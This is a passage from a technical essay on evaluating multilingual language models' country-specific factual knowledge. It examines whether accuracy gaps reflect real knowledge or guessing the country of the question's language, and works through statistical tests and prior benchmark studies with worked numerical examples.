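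No real model is this extreme, but a model that guesses the language's country only when it is unsure will also have an inflated gap. Guessing this way is a problem for a benchmark meant to measure what a model knows, though it may be sensible with real users, because people writing in Hindi probably ask about India more often than about Greece.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

To tell knowledge from guessing, researchers need to know how often a model names the home country both when it is right and when it is wrong. Signal detection theory is a standard method for this in psychology. The *hit rate* (*H*) is the share of questions about India that the model answers with "India". The *false-alarm rate* (*F*) is the share of questions about other countries that it answers with "India".

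The table uses invented numbers. Each model answers 100 questions about India and 100 about other countries.

| Model and question language | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors on other countries | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either model, in English | 70% | 10% | 40% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Model A, in Hindi | 90% | 30% | 40% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Model B, in Hindi | 90% | 10% | 40% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

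Both models' accuracy on Indian facts rises from 70% in English to 90% in Hindi. In Hindi, both have error rates of 10% on questions about India and 40% on questions about other countries, a gap of 30 points. But Model A wrongly answers "India" three times as often in Hindi as in English, while Model B does so no more often in Hindi than in English.

The last two columns separate these cases. *Sensitivity* measures how well a model distinguishes Indian facts from others, and *bias* measures how readily it says "India" at all:

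*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70% and 1.28 for 90%, and −0.52 for 30% and −1.28 for 10%. For Model A in Hindi, *d′* is 1.28 + 0.52, which comes to about 1.81 with unrounded values, the same as in English. Only its bias has changed, and a negative *c* means a bias towards answering "India". Model B's sensitivity has risen to 2.56, so it is better at recognising Indian facts in Hindi than in English.

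For the model that always answers "India", both rates are 100%, so their z-scores are infinite. A common fix is to subtract half an answer from each count, which makes both rates 99.5%. Sensitivity is then 0 and bias is −2.58, as they should be for a model that gives the same answer to every question.

These formulas assume that the model's evidence for "India" follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of question. A simpler calculation avoids that assumption. Suppose Model A knows 60% of the facts about every country in either language, and when it doesn't know, it answers "India" three-quarters of the time in Hindi and one-quarter of the time in English. Its hit and false-alarm rates would then match the table exactly (60 + 30 = 90% and 30% in Hindi, 60 + 10 = 70% and 10% in English), and the 20-point improvement would come entirely from guessing.

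### What the benchmark would have to report

Aggarwal and colleagues report how often each model was wrong, but not which countries it named instead. Readers can therefore calculate the hit rate, which is 100% minus the associative error rate, but not the false-alarm rate, which they would need to calculate sensitivity or bias.

A model's associative gap and its error rate on non-associative questions can be used to estimate how much guessing would be needed to explain the gap. If a model knows the same share of facts about every country, and its guesses about foreign countries are never right by luck, its false-alarm rate equals its associative gap, as with Model A. Gemma-2-2B had a gap of 36 points and got 46% of non-associative questions wrong, so guessing could explain its whole gap only if about 78% of those wrong answers named the home country. The figure is 76% for Llama-3-70B, and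 across the 14 models it ranges from 40% for Phi-3.5-4B to 82% for Llama-3-8B. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the benchmark's other 12 countries, only about 8% would name the home country.

These thresholds are high, especially for the more accurate models, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could still explain a large part of it. The two wrong answers mentioned earlier, about Dijon in Hindi and Surat in French, did not name the home country, but two examples are very weak evidence about thousands of answers.

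Finding out whether the models know the answer or guess the country of the language would require rerunning them and recording, for each question language, the correct country and the country the model gave. Refusals and answers outside the 13 countries would need their own category. The wrong answers would also have to be compared across languages, to see, for example, whether a model wrongly answers "India" more often in Hindi than in the other 12. Without that comparison, a model that answers "United States" too often in every language might appear to be guessing from the language when it is asked in English.

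### Evidence that models favour the home country

Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, found this kind of bias in mBERT, an early multilingual model trained on 104 editions of Wikipedia. mBERT fills in blanks rather than holding a conversation, so they gave it sentences such as "X was created in ___" and had it choose from a list of possible answers. They translated the sentences into 53 languages. For four of these they published the most frequent answers, with the number of times mBERT gave each one:

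| Language | "was created in" | "is a legal term in" | "is developed by" | "is a member of" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Japan (170), Italy (56) | India (12) | Microsoft (177) | FIFA (126) |
| German | Germany (217), Japan (70) | Germany (36) | Microsoft (153) | FIFA (118) |
| Dutch | Netherlands (172), Italy (50) | Netherlands (22) | Microsoft (200) | FIFA (157) |
| Italian | Italy (167), Japan (92) | Italy (31) | Microsoft (217) | FIFA (121) |

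mBERT named Italy as the place of creation about three times as often in Italian as in English, although the facts were the same in each language. The counts combine right and wrong answers, so some of the extra mentions of Italy may reflect facts that mBERT knew only in Italian. But accuracy rose from 35.0% with English alone to 41.1% when Kassner and colleagues took the answer that most languages agreed on. They attribute this partly to removing the bias of each language, which suggests that many of the extra answers naming a language's own country were wrong.

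A bias like this can even raise a model's score if the benchmark is unbalanced. *DLAMA* (2023) reports that "French" is the correct answer to 60.14% of the questions about people's native language in the same dataset. A model could therefore score about 60% on these questions by always answering "French", even if it knew nothing about the people.

Modern chatbots work differently from mBERT, so evidence from newer models is more useful. *FIBER* (Munis, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its benchmark has 14,281 prompts in English, Italian and Turkish, on topics such as capital cities, car brands and official languages. Some questions have one answer and others have several, such as the official languages of Canada. Munis and colleagues ranked a list of candidate answers by the probability each model assigned to them,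 rather than having the models write answers.

For 13 topics, they also listed the candidates that a biased model might favour. For the locations of sites, the Turkish list is Ankara, İstanbul and Türkiye, and the Italian list has eight entries, including Rome, Venice and Sicily. The bias score is the share of these candidates that appear in the model's top ten, averaged over the questions in a topic. It was between 0.86 and 0.93 for capital cities, official languages, the original languages of books and the languages spoken by polyglot celebrities. For the other topics, it was between 0.02 and 0.52. The average was 0.333 in Turkish and 0.312 in Italian, and the Turkish score was higher in 83% of the topics.

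These scores are hard to interpret as evidence that a model guesses the country of the question's language. A question about a capital has one correct answer, so at least nine of the top ten candidates must be wrong. If a model asked in Turkish for the capital of France ranks Paris first and Ankara eighth, its answer is correct, but Ankara still adds to the bias score. The scores also depend on the length of the lists, since three Turkish places fit into the top ten more easily than eight Italian ones. This may explain some of the difference between the languages.

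A bigger problem is the lack of a baseline. Munis and colleagues left English out of the bias scores because so many regions use it, and they do not report how high Italian candidates rank when the prompt is in English or Turkish. Rome might be in the top ten whatever the language. The benchmark asks the same questions in all three languages, so its data could be used to check this. Without that check, the scores show that home candidates often rank highly, but not that the language of the question is the cause.

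Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, gives a reason to doubt the high score for capitals. He asked four larger models, including Llama 4 Maverick, the same questions 20 times each in six languages and measured how much the mix of answers differed between languages. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, capitals differed least (0.125), while occupations (0.405) and cities of origin (0.397) differed most. So models may rank the home capital highly without often giving it as their answer. Manev measured only the size of the differences, so his results cannot show whether answers moved toward the home country.

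### When the default is another country

Models can default to a country other than the one tied to the question's language. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions that have different answers in different countries, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", without naming a country. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected from overlap with the correct local answers. Models often gave the American answer alongside a local one, but in 6.5% of responses they gave it instead of the local one. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the American one.

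Among countries that share a language, the models tended to favour those with more speakers. A default guess in Japanese would almost certainly be Japan, but in Arabic it might be Egypt, which has far more people than Saudi Arabia, the country paired with Arabic in the 13-language benchmark. Guessing Egypt would earn no point on an associative question. A model that guesses the United States by default when asked in Hindi or Thai would gain points on non-associative questions, which would narrow the gap.

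The pattern also varies with the language and the instructions. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that when no country was named, questions in Chinese about topics such as taxes and labour unions reliably led to answers based on China's institutions. Answers in English were spread over several countries unless the instructions required a single answer, in which case most were American. Both studies deliberately left the country open, so a model could have learned every country's rules and still default to one. This default may differ from the country a model guesses when it cannot recall where an artist was born.

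### Answers that are not countries

One argument against the guessing explanation is that models also do better in the local language when the answer is a person, a date or a place. A model can get some questions right by always answering "Japan" when asked in Japanese, but no single name or year would be right for many questions. On GeoFact-X, which has answers of this kind, three of the four models still did better in the local language.

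That is good evidence that guessing the country is not the only cause, but guessing may still contribute to the larger gaps on the 13-language benchmark.

Guesses can also be local without naming a country. If a model does not know which city a Japanese company is based in, "Tokyo" is a good guess, and a question in Japanese may make that guess more likely. In the mBERT results, the most common answer to "X has the position of ___" was "bishop" in English but "mayor" in Dutch, while "Microsoft" and "FIFA" remained the most common answers to their prompts in all four languages. So the risk depends on the kind of answer, and is probably smallest for exact dates and full names. MultiLoKo cannot rule out local guesses either, because all the questions behind its mother tongue effect are about local topics, where such a guess never lowers the model's score.

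*NameBERT* (2026) looked directly at wrong answers, using 1,041 English questions whose answers are people's names. GPT-4o got only 33.6% right. The origins of the wrong names largely matched those of the correct ones, whereas English names would have been overrepresented among the mistakes if the model had guessed them when it didn't know the answer. This is reassuring for questions of this kind, though the test covered only one language.

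### Clues in names

Models can also guess a country from a person's name. *E-BERT* (2019) illustrates this with a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais, whose first name is typically French, spoke French. The contestant then answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname. BERT, an English model, gave the same two answers. A filter that removed questions with revealing names cut 56% of the nationality questions from a standard test. After this filter and another that removed questions containing their own answers (such as "Australian Senate"), BERT's score on the whole test fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

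Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, asked models about invented people, so there were no facts to recall. GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models still often gave the same answer when the question was reworded. Of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly, they judged that 510 probably depended on surface clues. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, found that many of the facts mBERT answered correctly were missing from its training text but easy to infer, such as that Go Hyeon-jeong's native language is Korean. Without a check of the training text, these answers would look like cross-lingual transfer.

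Newer models are good at guessing nationality from a name. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) had a language model recall famous people with similar names, and this method identified the correct one of 99 nationalities for about 82% of names.

A Japanese name looks Japanese in a French question too, so name clues do not inflate the gap the way default-country guesses do. If name clues work equally well in every language, they raise accuracy on both kinds of question and may hide a lack of transfer. They could widen the gap if a name is more revealing in its original script. For example, names written in Chinese characters lose information when spelled in the Latin alphabet.

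A model can also combine the two kinds of clue. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) notes that even people struggle to tell Belarusian names from Ukrainian ones, or Argentine from Uruguayan. The 13-language benchmark includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as India and Nepal, and many names would fit either country in each pair. If a model has narrowed a Ukrainian politician's country down to Russia or Ukraine, the language of the question could determine which one it picks. It would then answer correctly in Ukrainian and wrongly in Russian without having learned who the person was.

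A good test would use invented people whose names fit two countries. Researchers could ask in each of the 13 languages where each person comes from and count how often models name each country. Since there is no fact to recall, any consistent shift toward the country of the question's language would come from guessing that country by default.

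## How the gap is tested statistically

Chance can inflate the associative gap too. Each country in the 13-language benchmark has only about 62 facts, and a different 62 might have produced a different gap. Aggarwal and colleagues used a t-test to check whether chance alone could explain the gap and reported a significant result for all 14 models. Their test has several flaws, but the two largest probably made the evidence look weaker than it was.

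### The two-sample t-test

A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the difference that chance would typically produce. Suppose a model's error rates are 4%, 8% and 12% in three associative cells, and 14%, 18% and 22% in three non-associative ones. The averages are 8% and 18%, a gap of 10 percentage points.

The standard deviation (*s*) measures how far the values in a group typically lie from their average. The calculation squares each value's distance from the average, adds up the squares, divides by one less than the number of values, and takes the square root. For both groups here, the result is √((16 + 0 + 16) / 2) = 4 points.

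The standard error (SE) measures how much the gap itself would vary if researchers repeated the study with new cells. It shrinks as the groups get larger:

SE = *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

With three cells in each group, the standard error of the gap is 4 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 3.27 points. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives *t* = 10 / 3.27 = 3.06.

The *p*-value is the probability of getting a *t* at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the two groups had the same true average. Here it is about 0.04. By convention, researchers call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05, which requires a *t* of at least 2.78 with six values but only 1.97 with 169. Because the calculation assumes there is no true difference, a *p*-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4% chance that the gap is due to chance.

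### Rebuilding the published test

Aggarwal and colleagues report *t* and *p* but not which version of the test they ran or which values they compared, so the calculation below is a reconstruction. For Llama-3-70B, they give error rates of 2.36 ± 5.12% and 9.85 ± 10.54%, with *t* = 2.52 and *p* = 0.01.

The numbers after the ± signs must measure the spread between cells. A single answer is either right or wrong, so at an error rate of 2.36%, individual answers would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, not 5. A test on the 10,426 individual answers would also have produced a *t* of about 7.

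There are 13 associative cells and 156 non-associative ones. The standard t-test pools the two standard deviations into one, giving the larger group more weight:

- *s*² = (12 × 5.12² + 155 × 10.54²) / 167 = 105.0, so *s* = 10.25
- SE = 10.25 × √(1/13 + 1/156) = 2.96
- *t* = 7.49 / 2.96 = 2.53

This is 0.01 higher than the published figure. The difference disappears if the ± figures were calculated by dividing by the number of cells instead of one less. Python's NumPy and SciPy libraries would produce this combination by default, since NumPy divides by the full number and SciPy's t-test pools the deviations. With that adjustment, Gemma-2-2B's gap of 35.80 points has a standard error of 8.81, which gives the published *t* = 4.06. The same method reproduces all 14 published *t*-values to two decimal places, so the reconstruction is almost certainly right.

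Pooling is appropriate if both groups have the same spread. For Llama-3-70B, the error rates of the associative cells varied only half as much as the others, and pooling treats them as if they varied almost as much. Welch's version of the test keeps the two spreads separate:

SE = √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

This lowers the standard error to about 1.7 and raises *t* to 4.4 (or 4.5 if the ± figures are ordinary standard deviations). The *p*-value falls from 0.013 to below 0.001. Welch's test doesn't strengthen the result this much for every model, but all 14 gaps remain significant. The weakest result is for Orca-2-7B, with a *p*-value of about 0.02.

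Both versions work best when the values roughly follow a bell curve. Llama-3-70B's associative error rates cannot follow one, because they average 2.36% with a standard deviation of 5 points and cannot go below zero. Most of the 13 cells must be near zero, with one or two much higher. With so few cells, the exact *p*-value is not very reliable.

### What the cells have in common

A more serious problem is that the t-test treats the 169 cells as unrelated. In fact, all 13 Swahili cells depend on how well the model understands Swahili, and all 13 cells about Kenya use the same facts. A simple model of the error rate in each cell makes these connections explicit:

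error = average + language + country + match + noise

All cells in the same language share a language term, and all cells about the same country share a country term. The match term is zero for non-associative cells and, if matching helps, negative for associative ones. Noise is what remains after these three terms. The invented error rates below show how these terms affect the t-test.

| Question language | United States | Japan | India | Kenya |
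| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 6% | 19% | 34% | 39% |
| Japanese | 34% | 20% | 36% | 53% |
| Hindi | 30% | 46% | 27% | 51% |
| Swahili | 39% | 43% | 56% | 43% |

The four associative cells have an average error rate of 24% and the other twelve average 40%, a gap of 16 points. Each language and each country makes up a quarter of both groups. If all four Swahili error rates rose by 12 points, both averages would rise by 3 points and the gap would still be 16. The language and country terms therefore cancel out of the gap in a full square table with equal weights.

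The t-test counts all the variation within each group as chance, so predictable differences, such as the one between English and Swahili, increase the standard error. In this table, the t-test gives a standard error of 6.8 points and a *t* of 2.4 (*p* of about 0.03). The model above removes the language and country differences before estimating the standard error. The gap is still 16 points, but the standard error drops to 2.9 points and *t* rises to 5.5 (*p* below 0.001).

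The published test probably has the same problem. Gemma-2-2B's non-associative error rates had a standard deviation of 31 points. Having only 62 facts per country would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points at most, so the rates must differ for other reasons. Some of the variation may come from particular combinations, such as Hindi with Nepal, but languages and countries probably explain much of it. In *Learn Globally, Speak Locally*, for example, models did better on the United States than on Kenya or Thailand even when the question was in a language foreign to all three. Aggarwal and colleagues published charts of each model's error rates by language and country, so other researchers could redo the test this way.

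### Gaps within one group of languages

The cancelling works only when the gap is calculated over the whole square table. Suppose a researcher calculates a separate gap for each half of the invented table. The gap is 23 points for English and Japanese but 9 for Hindi and Swahili, so matching seems to matter far more for English and Japanese.

But the associative questions in the top half are about the United States and Japan, which have low error rates in most languages, and those in the bottom half are about India and Kenya, which have high error rates. Subtracting each country's average from its column before calculating the gaps changes them to 14 and 18 points, which reverses their order. The 13-language benchmark's separate gaps for high-, medium- and low-resource languages have no such correction.

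The reverse problem arises when researchers test one country's facts in different languages, because models are stronger in some languages than in others. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. They gave ten open-weight models 960 questions, divided equally among topics tied to English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. They asked each question in all six languages and requested answers in all six.

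For the English topics, accuracy was 27 points higher when both question and answer were in English than when neither was. For the Korean and Hindi topics, using the matching language made no detectable difference. Yeom and colleagues then fitted a regression that controlled for the models' overall accuracy with each combination of question and answer language. After this adjustment, the advantage of matching was 17.5 points for Korean, 18.9 for Hindi and −5 for English. The benefit for Korean and Hindi did not show up in the raw comparison because the alternatives included English, in which the models were generally more accurate.

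An automated judge marked the answers, and it was stricter than human reviewers on answers in Hindi and Chinese. The regression also removes the effect of this extra strictness if it was the same for every topic, but the human-reviewed sample was too small to check that closely.

### Fourteen models at once

If 14 models had no true gap and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The usual fix is to require a smaller *p*-value. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0036 for 14 models. Holm's correction compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/14, the next smallest with 0.05/13 and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. The table shows both corrections applied to *p*-values recalculated from the reconstructed test.

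| Model | *t* | *p* | Holm threshold | Passes Bonferroni | Passes Holm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.06 | 0.0001 | 0.0036 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.03 | 0.0001 | 0.0038 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.85 | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | Yes | Yes |
| Phi-3-4B | 3.65 | 0.0004 | 0.0045 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 3.42 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.09 | 0.0023 | 0.0056 | Yes | Yes |
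| Phi-3.5-4B | 3.09 | 0.0024 | 0.0063 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.07 | 0.0025 | 0.0071 | Yes | Yes |
| Phi-3-14B | 2.93 | 0.0038 | 0.0083 | No | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.90 | 0.0043 | 0.0100 | No | Yes |
| Orca-2-7B | 2.60 | 0.0102 | 0.0125 | No | Yes |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.54 | 0.0119 | 0.0167 | No | Yes |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.52 | 0.0126 | 0.0250 | No | Yes |
| Phi-4-14B | 2.35 | 0.0200 | 0.0500 | No | Yes |

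The gap is significant for eight models under Bonferroni's correction and for all 14 under Holm's. Both corrections keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the tests are related, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni's, which is stricter. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's correction to every comparison between models, including those a researcher might not have chosen to report.

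The correction can change conclusions when the evidence is weaker. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards.

The 14 significant results are also not independent. If each model had an even chance of a positive gap and the models' errors were unrelated, the probability of 14 positive gaps would be one in 16,384. But the models answered the same 802 questions in the same translations, and the same judge marked their answers. A bad Thai translation of an American landmark could add a non-associative error for all 14. The models are also related, since 11 of them belong to the Llama, Gemma and Phi families, and Orca-2 builds on Llama 2.

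The more strongly the chance errors in the models' gaps correlate, the more this overlap reduces the precision of the average gap. The average of *n* gaps with correlation *r* is about as precise as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. If the correlation were 0.5, the average across the 14 models would be about as precise as an average across 14 / 7.5, or about 1.9, independent models. The results from all 14 still show that the gap is not peculiar to one developer's training methods. Researchers need new questions to find out whether the gap depends on these particular ones, and adding a fifteenth model would not help much.

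### McNemar's test for the same fact in two languages

Facts vary widely in difficulty, and a test can remove much of that variation by comparing a model's answers to the same question in each language. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about India in both Hindi and English. It gets 70 right in both languages, 10 wrong in both, 15 right only in Hindi and 5 right only in English. Its accuracy is 85% in Hindi and 75% in English.

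McNemar's test leaves out the 80 questions that had the same result in both languages. If the language made no difference, each of the other 20 would be equally likely to favour Hindi or English. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would then be 0.041. Treating the 85% and 75% as results from two unrelated sets of questions would have given a *p*-value of about 0.075.

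An approximate version of the test uses the formula (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the two counts. In the example, this gives 100 / 20 = 5, which corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.025. The exact calculation is safer with counts this small. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the approximate formula to compare 17 models' responses to the same prompts in Chinese and English.

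In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) ran the exact test on a much larger scale. They collected exam questions in 91 languages, had GPT-5.5 translate them into English, and tested models on both versions. They ran a separate significance test for each combination of model and language, using only region-specific questions. For four leading commercial models, 210 of 355 tests were significant, and 208 of those favoured the original language. For 20 open-weight models, 855 of 1,800 were significant, and 674 of those favoured English. Chance cannot explain either set of results, because at a threshold of 0.05 it would produce only about 18 significant results in 355 tests and 90 in 1,800.

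These tests show that the language matters, but they do not separate the match effect from the language effect. Romanou and colleagues therefore also included questions with no connection to a region, such as mathematics and physics. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original language than in English on these questions, and 11.9 points higher on questions about local knowledge that is rarely documented elsewhere, a difference of 6.3 points. The much weaker Qwen 3-8B did better in English on both kinds of question, by 9.6 points on those with no regional connection and 3.2 points on those about local knowledge, so the same subtraction gives 6.4 points in favour of the original language.

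Translation may account for part of this. Humans did not check all of GPT-5.5's translations, and translating the name of a regional dish probably loses more meaning than translating an equation.

Romanou and colleagues did the subtraction differently and found a small difference in the opposite direction. They took the questions that each model answered correctly in English and calculated the share it got wrong in the original language. For 16 of the 20 open-weight models, this share was higher for regional questions than for the others, though never by more than 5.8 points. But all the questions have four options, so some correct answers in English are lucky guesses, which the model is unlikely to repeat in another language. Regional questions are harder for these models, so they probably involve more guessing. That alone could produce a difference of this size, so the comparison of overall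 accuracies seems more informative.

### Shuffling the countries

A permutation test compares the gap under the real pairing of languages with countries to the gaps under other pairings. It leaves every error rate in its cell and changes only which cells count as associative. In the invented table, a researcher could pair English with Japan, Japanese with the United States, Hindi with India and Swahili with Kenya. The associative cells would then have error rates of 19%, 34%, 27% and 43%, and the gap would be 7 points.

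There are 24 ways to pair four languages with four countries. The true pairing has a gap of 16 points, and the other 23 have gaps between −10.3 and 7. If matching had no effect, the true pairing would be no more likely than any other to have the largest gap, so the *p*-value is 1/24, or 0.042.

The test does not assume a normal distribution. Differences between languages and between countries cancel from the gap in every pairing, so they cannot produce a false result. However, a small table cannot give strong evidence. With four languages, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.042. The five languages and five countries in GeoFact-X allow 120 pairings and a minimum *p*-value of 0.008. Thirteen languages allow about 6.2 billion pairings, so a researcher would test a random sample of perhaps 10,000.

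Related languages make the test conservative. Some false pairings would match Hindi with Nepal or Russian with Ukraine, where the language may help, so these pairings would have larger gaps than a truly arbitrary pairing. To test all 14 models together, a researcher can apply each shuffled pairing to every model and average the gaps, so that errors the models share affect the true and false pairings alike.

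### Giving every question its own difficulty

McNemar's test uses two languages at a time, and the permutation test uses only the averages in the cells. Logistic regression can use every answer at once. It predicts the probability *P* that an answer is correct by adding up contributions on the scale of log-odds:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = average + language + country + match + question

The last term gives each question its own difficulty. 802 difficulties are too many to estimate reliably one by one, so the model treats them as *random effects*, meaning values drawn from a bell curve whose width is estimated from the data. This pulls extreme estimates based on little evidence towards the average. The model can treat languages the same way.

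Suppose the average is 0, Hindi and Japanese each contribute −0.5, India contributes 0.3, and a match between language and country contributes 0.9. A hard question about India, with a difficulty term of −1, totals −1.2 in Japanese and −0.3 in Hindi, giving probabilities of 23% and 43%. An easy question, with a term of 2, totals 1.8 and 2.7, giving 86% and 94%. The match effect is 0.9 in log-odds for both questions, but it raises the probability by about 19 points on the hard question and 8 on the easy one.

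Leaving out the question term makes the estimated difference less precise. When Mandujano Reyes included only the subject of each exam question, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30.

Romanou and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to the open-weight models' answers to questions with no regional content. Asking in the original language instead of English lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.37 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.62), which multiplies the odds by about 0.7. They also tested whether the language difference was smaller in larger models. The estimate was slightly positive (0.08, interval −0.21 to 0.45), but the data are compatible with the difference shrinking, growing or staying the same as models get larger.

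A regression that covers several models needs more terms. For example, one model may be unusually weak in Thai. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical problems, allows for this with a random effect for each combination of model and language. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) uses a simpler regression, which measures effects in percentage points and gives every model and question a fixed adjustment. Percentage points make the results easier to read, but this kind of regression can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%.

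No one appears to have fitted a regression with a match term to the answers from the 13-language benchmark. Such a regression would be the most complete single analysis of that data, because it could estimate the match effect while controlling for language, country and question difficulty.

### Resampling whole facts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. Suppose a benchmark has four facts, each asked in 13 languages. The gap for a fact is the error rate in the 12 non-associative languages minus the error rate in the associative one.

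| City | Wrong in the associative language? | Wrong in the other 12 | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mumbai | No | 2 | 17 |
| Surat | No | 9 | 75 |
| Osaka | No | 3 | 25 |
| Kisumu | Yes | 6 | −50 |

The average gap is 17 points. The researcher draws four facts at random, allowing repeats. Drawing Osaka, Mumbai and Surat twice gives an average of 48 points, while replacing both Surats with Kisumu gives −15. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form an approximate 95% confidence interval, which would be very wide with only four facts.

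Each draw must take a fact together with all 13 of its answers. Drawing the answers separately would treat the benchmark as 10,426 independent pieces of evidence, when it contains only 802 facts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this kind of mistake can understate the standard error, using MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for Anthropic's models, while grouping the versions of each problem gave 1.62.

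Those figures are for the average score. The effect on a gap may be smaller or reversed, because a fact that is hard in every language raises the error rate in both languages being compared, and this partly cancels out. Grouping by fact is correct in either case. Mistakes in this area may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Messing that found standard errors 40 to 60% too small in typical evaluations, and it resamples whole questions for this reason.

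For the 13-language benchmark, a researcher should resample the facts for each country separately, so that every sample has the same number of facts about Nepal and about France. Yeom and colleagues did this by topic. They point out that their intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions, since they held the ten models fixed. Similarly, resampling facts about the 13 countries would show how much the gap depends on those facts, but not whether it would be similar for other languages, such as Vietnamese or Hungarian.

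### A small *p*-value and a large gap

A *p*-value does not measure how large a gap is. In the 13-language benchmark, Phi-4-14B had a gap of 17 points and a *t* of 2.35. Llama-3-70B had a gap of 7 points but a slightly higher *t* of 2.52, because its error rates varied much less between cells.

A confidence interval shows the size of the gap and how uncertain it is. The reconstructed standard errors give 95% intervals of 1.6 to 13.4 points for Llama-3-70B and 2.8 to 31.8 points for Phi-4-14B. Both exclude zero, but Phi-4-14B's gap could be small or very large. Removing the language and country differences would probably narrow both intervals considerably.

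For someone deciding which language to ask in, the difference in percentage points is more useful than an effect size or eta-squared. The effect size some researchers use is the gap divided by the pooled standard deviation. Every model has the same 13 and 156 cells, so this effect size is always *t* divided by 3.46 and adds no information beyond *t*. By this measure, Llama-3-70B's gap (0.73) is larger than Phi-4-14B's (0.68). Eta-squared, the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains, also depends on how much scores vary for other reasons.

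da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, report their main result this way. They had five models read the same articles in different languages and answer questions about them in English. Scores were 0.078 lower on average when the article was not in English, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.072 to 0.084 from resampling whole articles. They add that this is about 17% of the English score.

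Counting significant results is also a poor way to compare languages, because significance depends on the number of questions. *INCLUDE-2.0* has 24,102 questions in Persian and 130 in Slovak. A 2-point gap between Persian and English could easily be significant, while an 8-point gap between Slovak and English might not be.

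## Whether a country's own language is the best one to ask in

Even when there is a match effect, a country's own language may not be the best one to ask in, because English may have a larger general advantage. Some researchers who compared languages directly found that strong models did better on local questions in the local language, while others found that models usually did better in English or another foreign language. As of late 2026, the local language is probably the better choice for little-known local facts if a leading model handles that language well. English is usually safer with weaker models and low-resource languages.

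### An early surprise

In *GeoMLAMA*, Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022) expected models to know most about a country when asked in its own language. They had 11 multilingual models, all older than today's chatbots, complete sentences such as "In traditional Chinese weddings, the color of wedding dress is usually ___" from a list of possible answers. The sentences covered the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya, in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili.

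Iran was the only country whose own language worked best for questions about it. English worked best for questions about China and India, Persian worked best for the United States, and Chinese and Persian tied for best for Kenya.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the cause is reporting bias, the tendency not to write down what everyone around you already knows. Indians, for example, have little reason to mention which side of a car the driver sits on. As evidence, they counted the Wikipedia sentences that mention China, rice and staple food together, and found 25 in English and 3 in Chinese. But the English edition was 7.6 times larger, so the rate per sentence was nearly the same, and three sentences are a very small sample.

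The ranking of languages is also uncertain. Most scores were between 30% and 40%, not far above random guessing, and each country had only about 25 distinct prompts per language. Persian scored highest for the United States in all 11 models, even though it was one of the weakest languages overall. This seems more likely to be a quirk of the test than evidence that models answer questions about the United States most accurately in Persian.

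The scoring may also have put home languages at a disadvantage. Yin and colleagues scored each answer, then subtracted the score it received when the sentence named no country. If a Chinese sentence about weddings already makes "red" likely without mentioning China, adding "Chinese" raises its score little, and the subtraction removes most of the advantage of asking in Chinese.

### Local questions in the local language and in English

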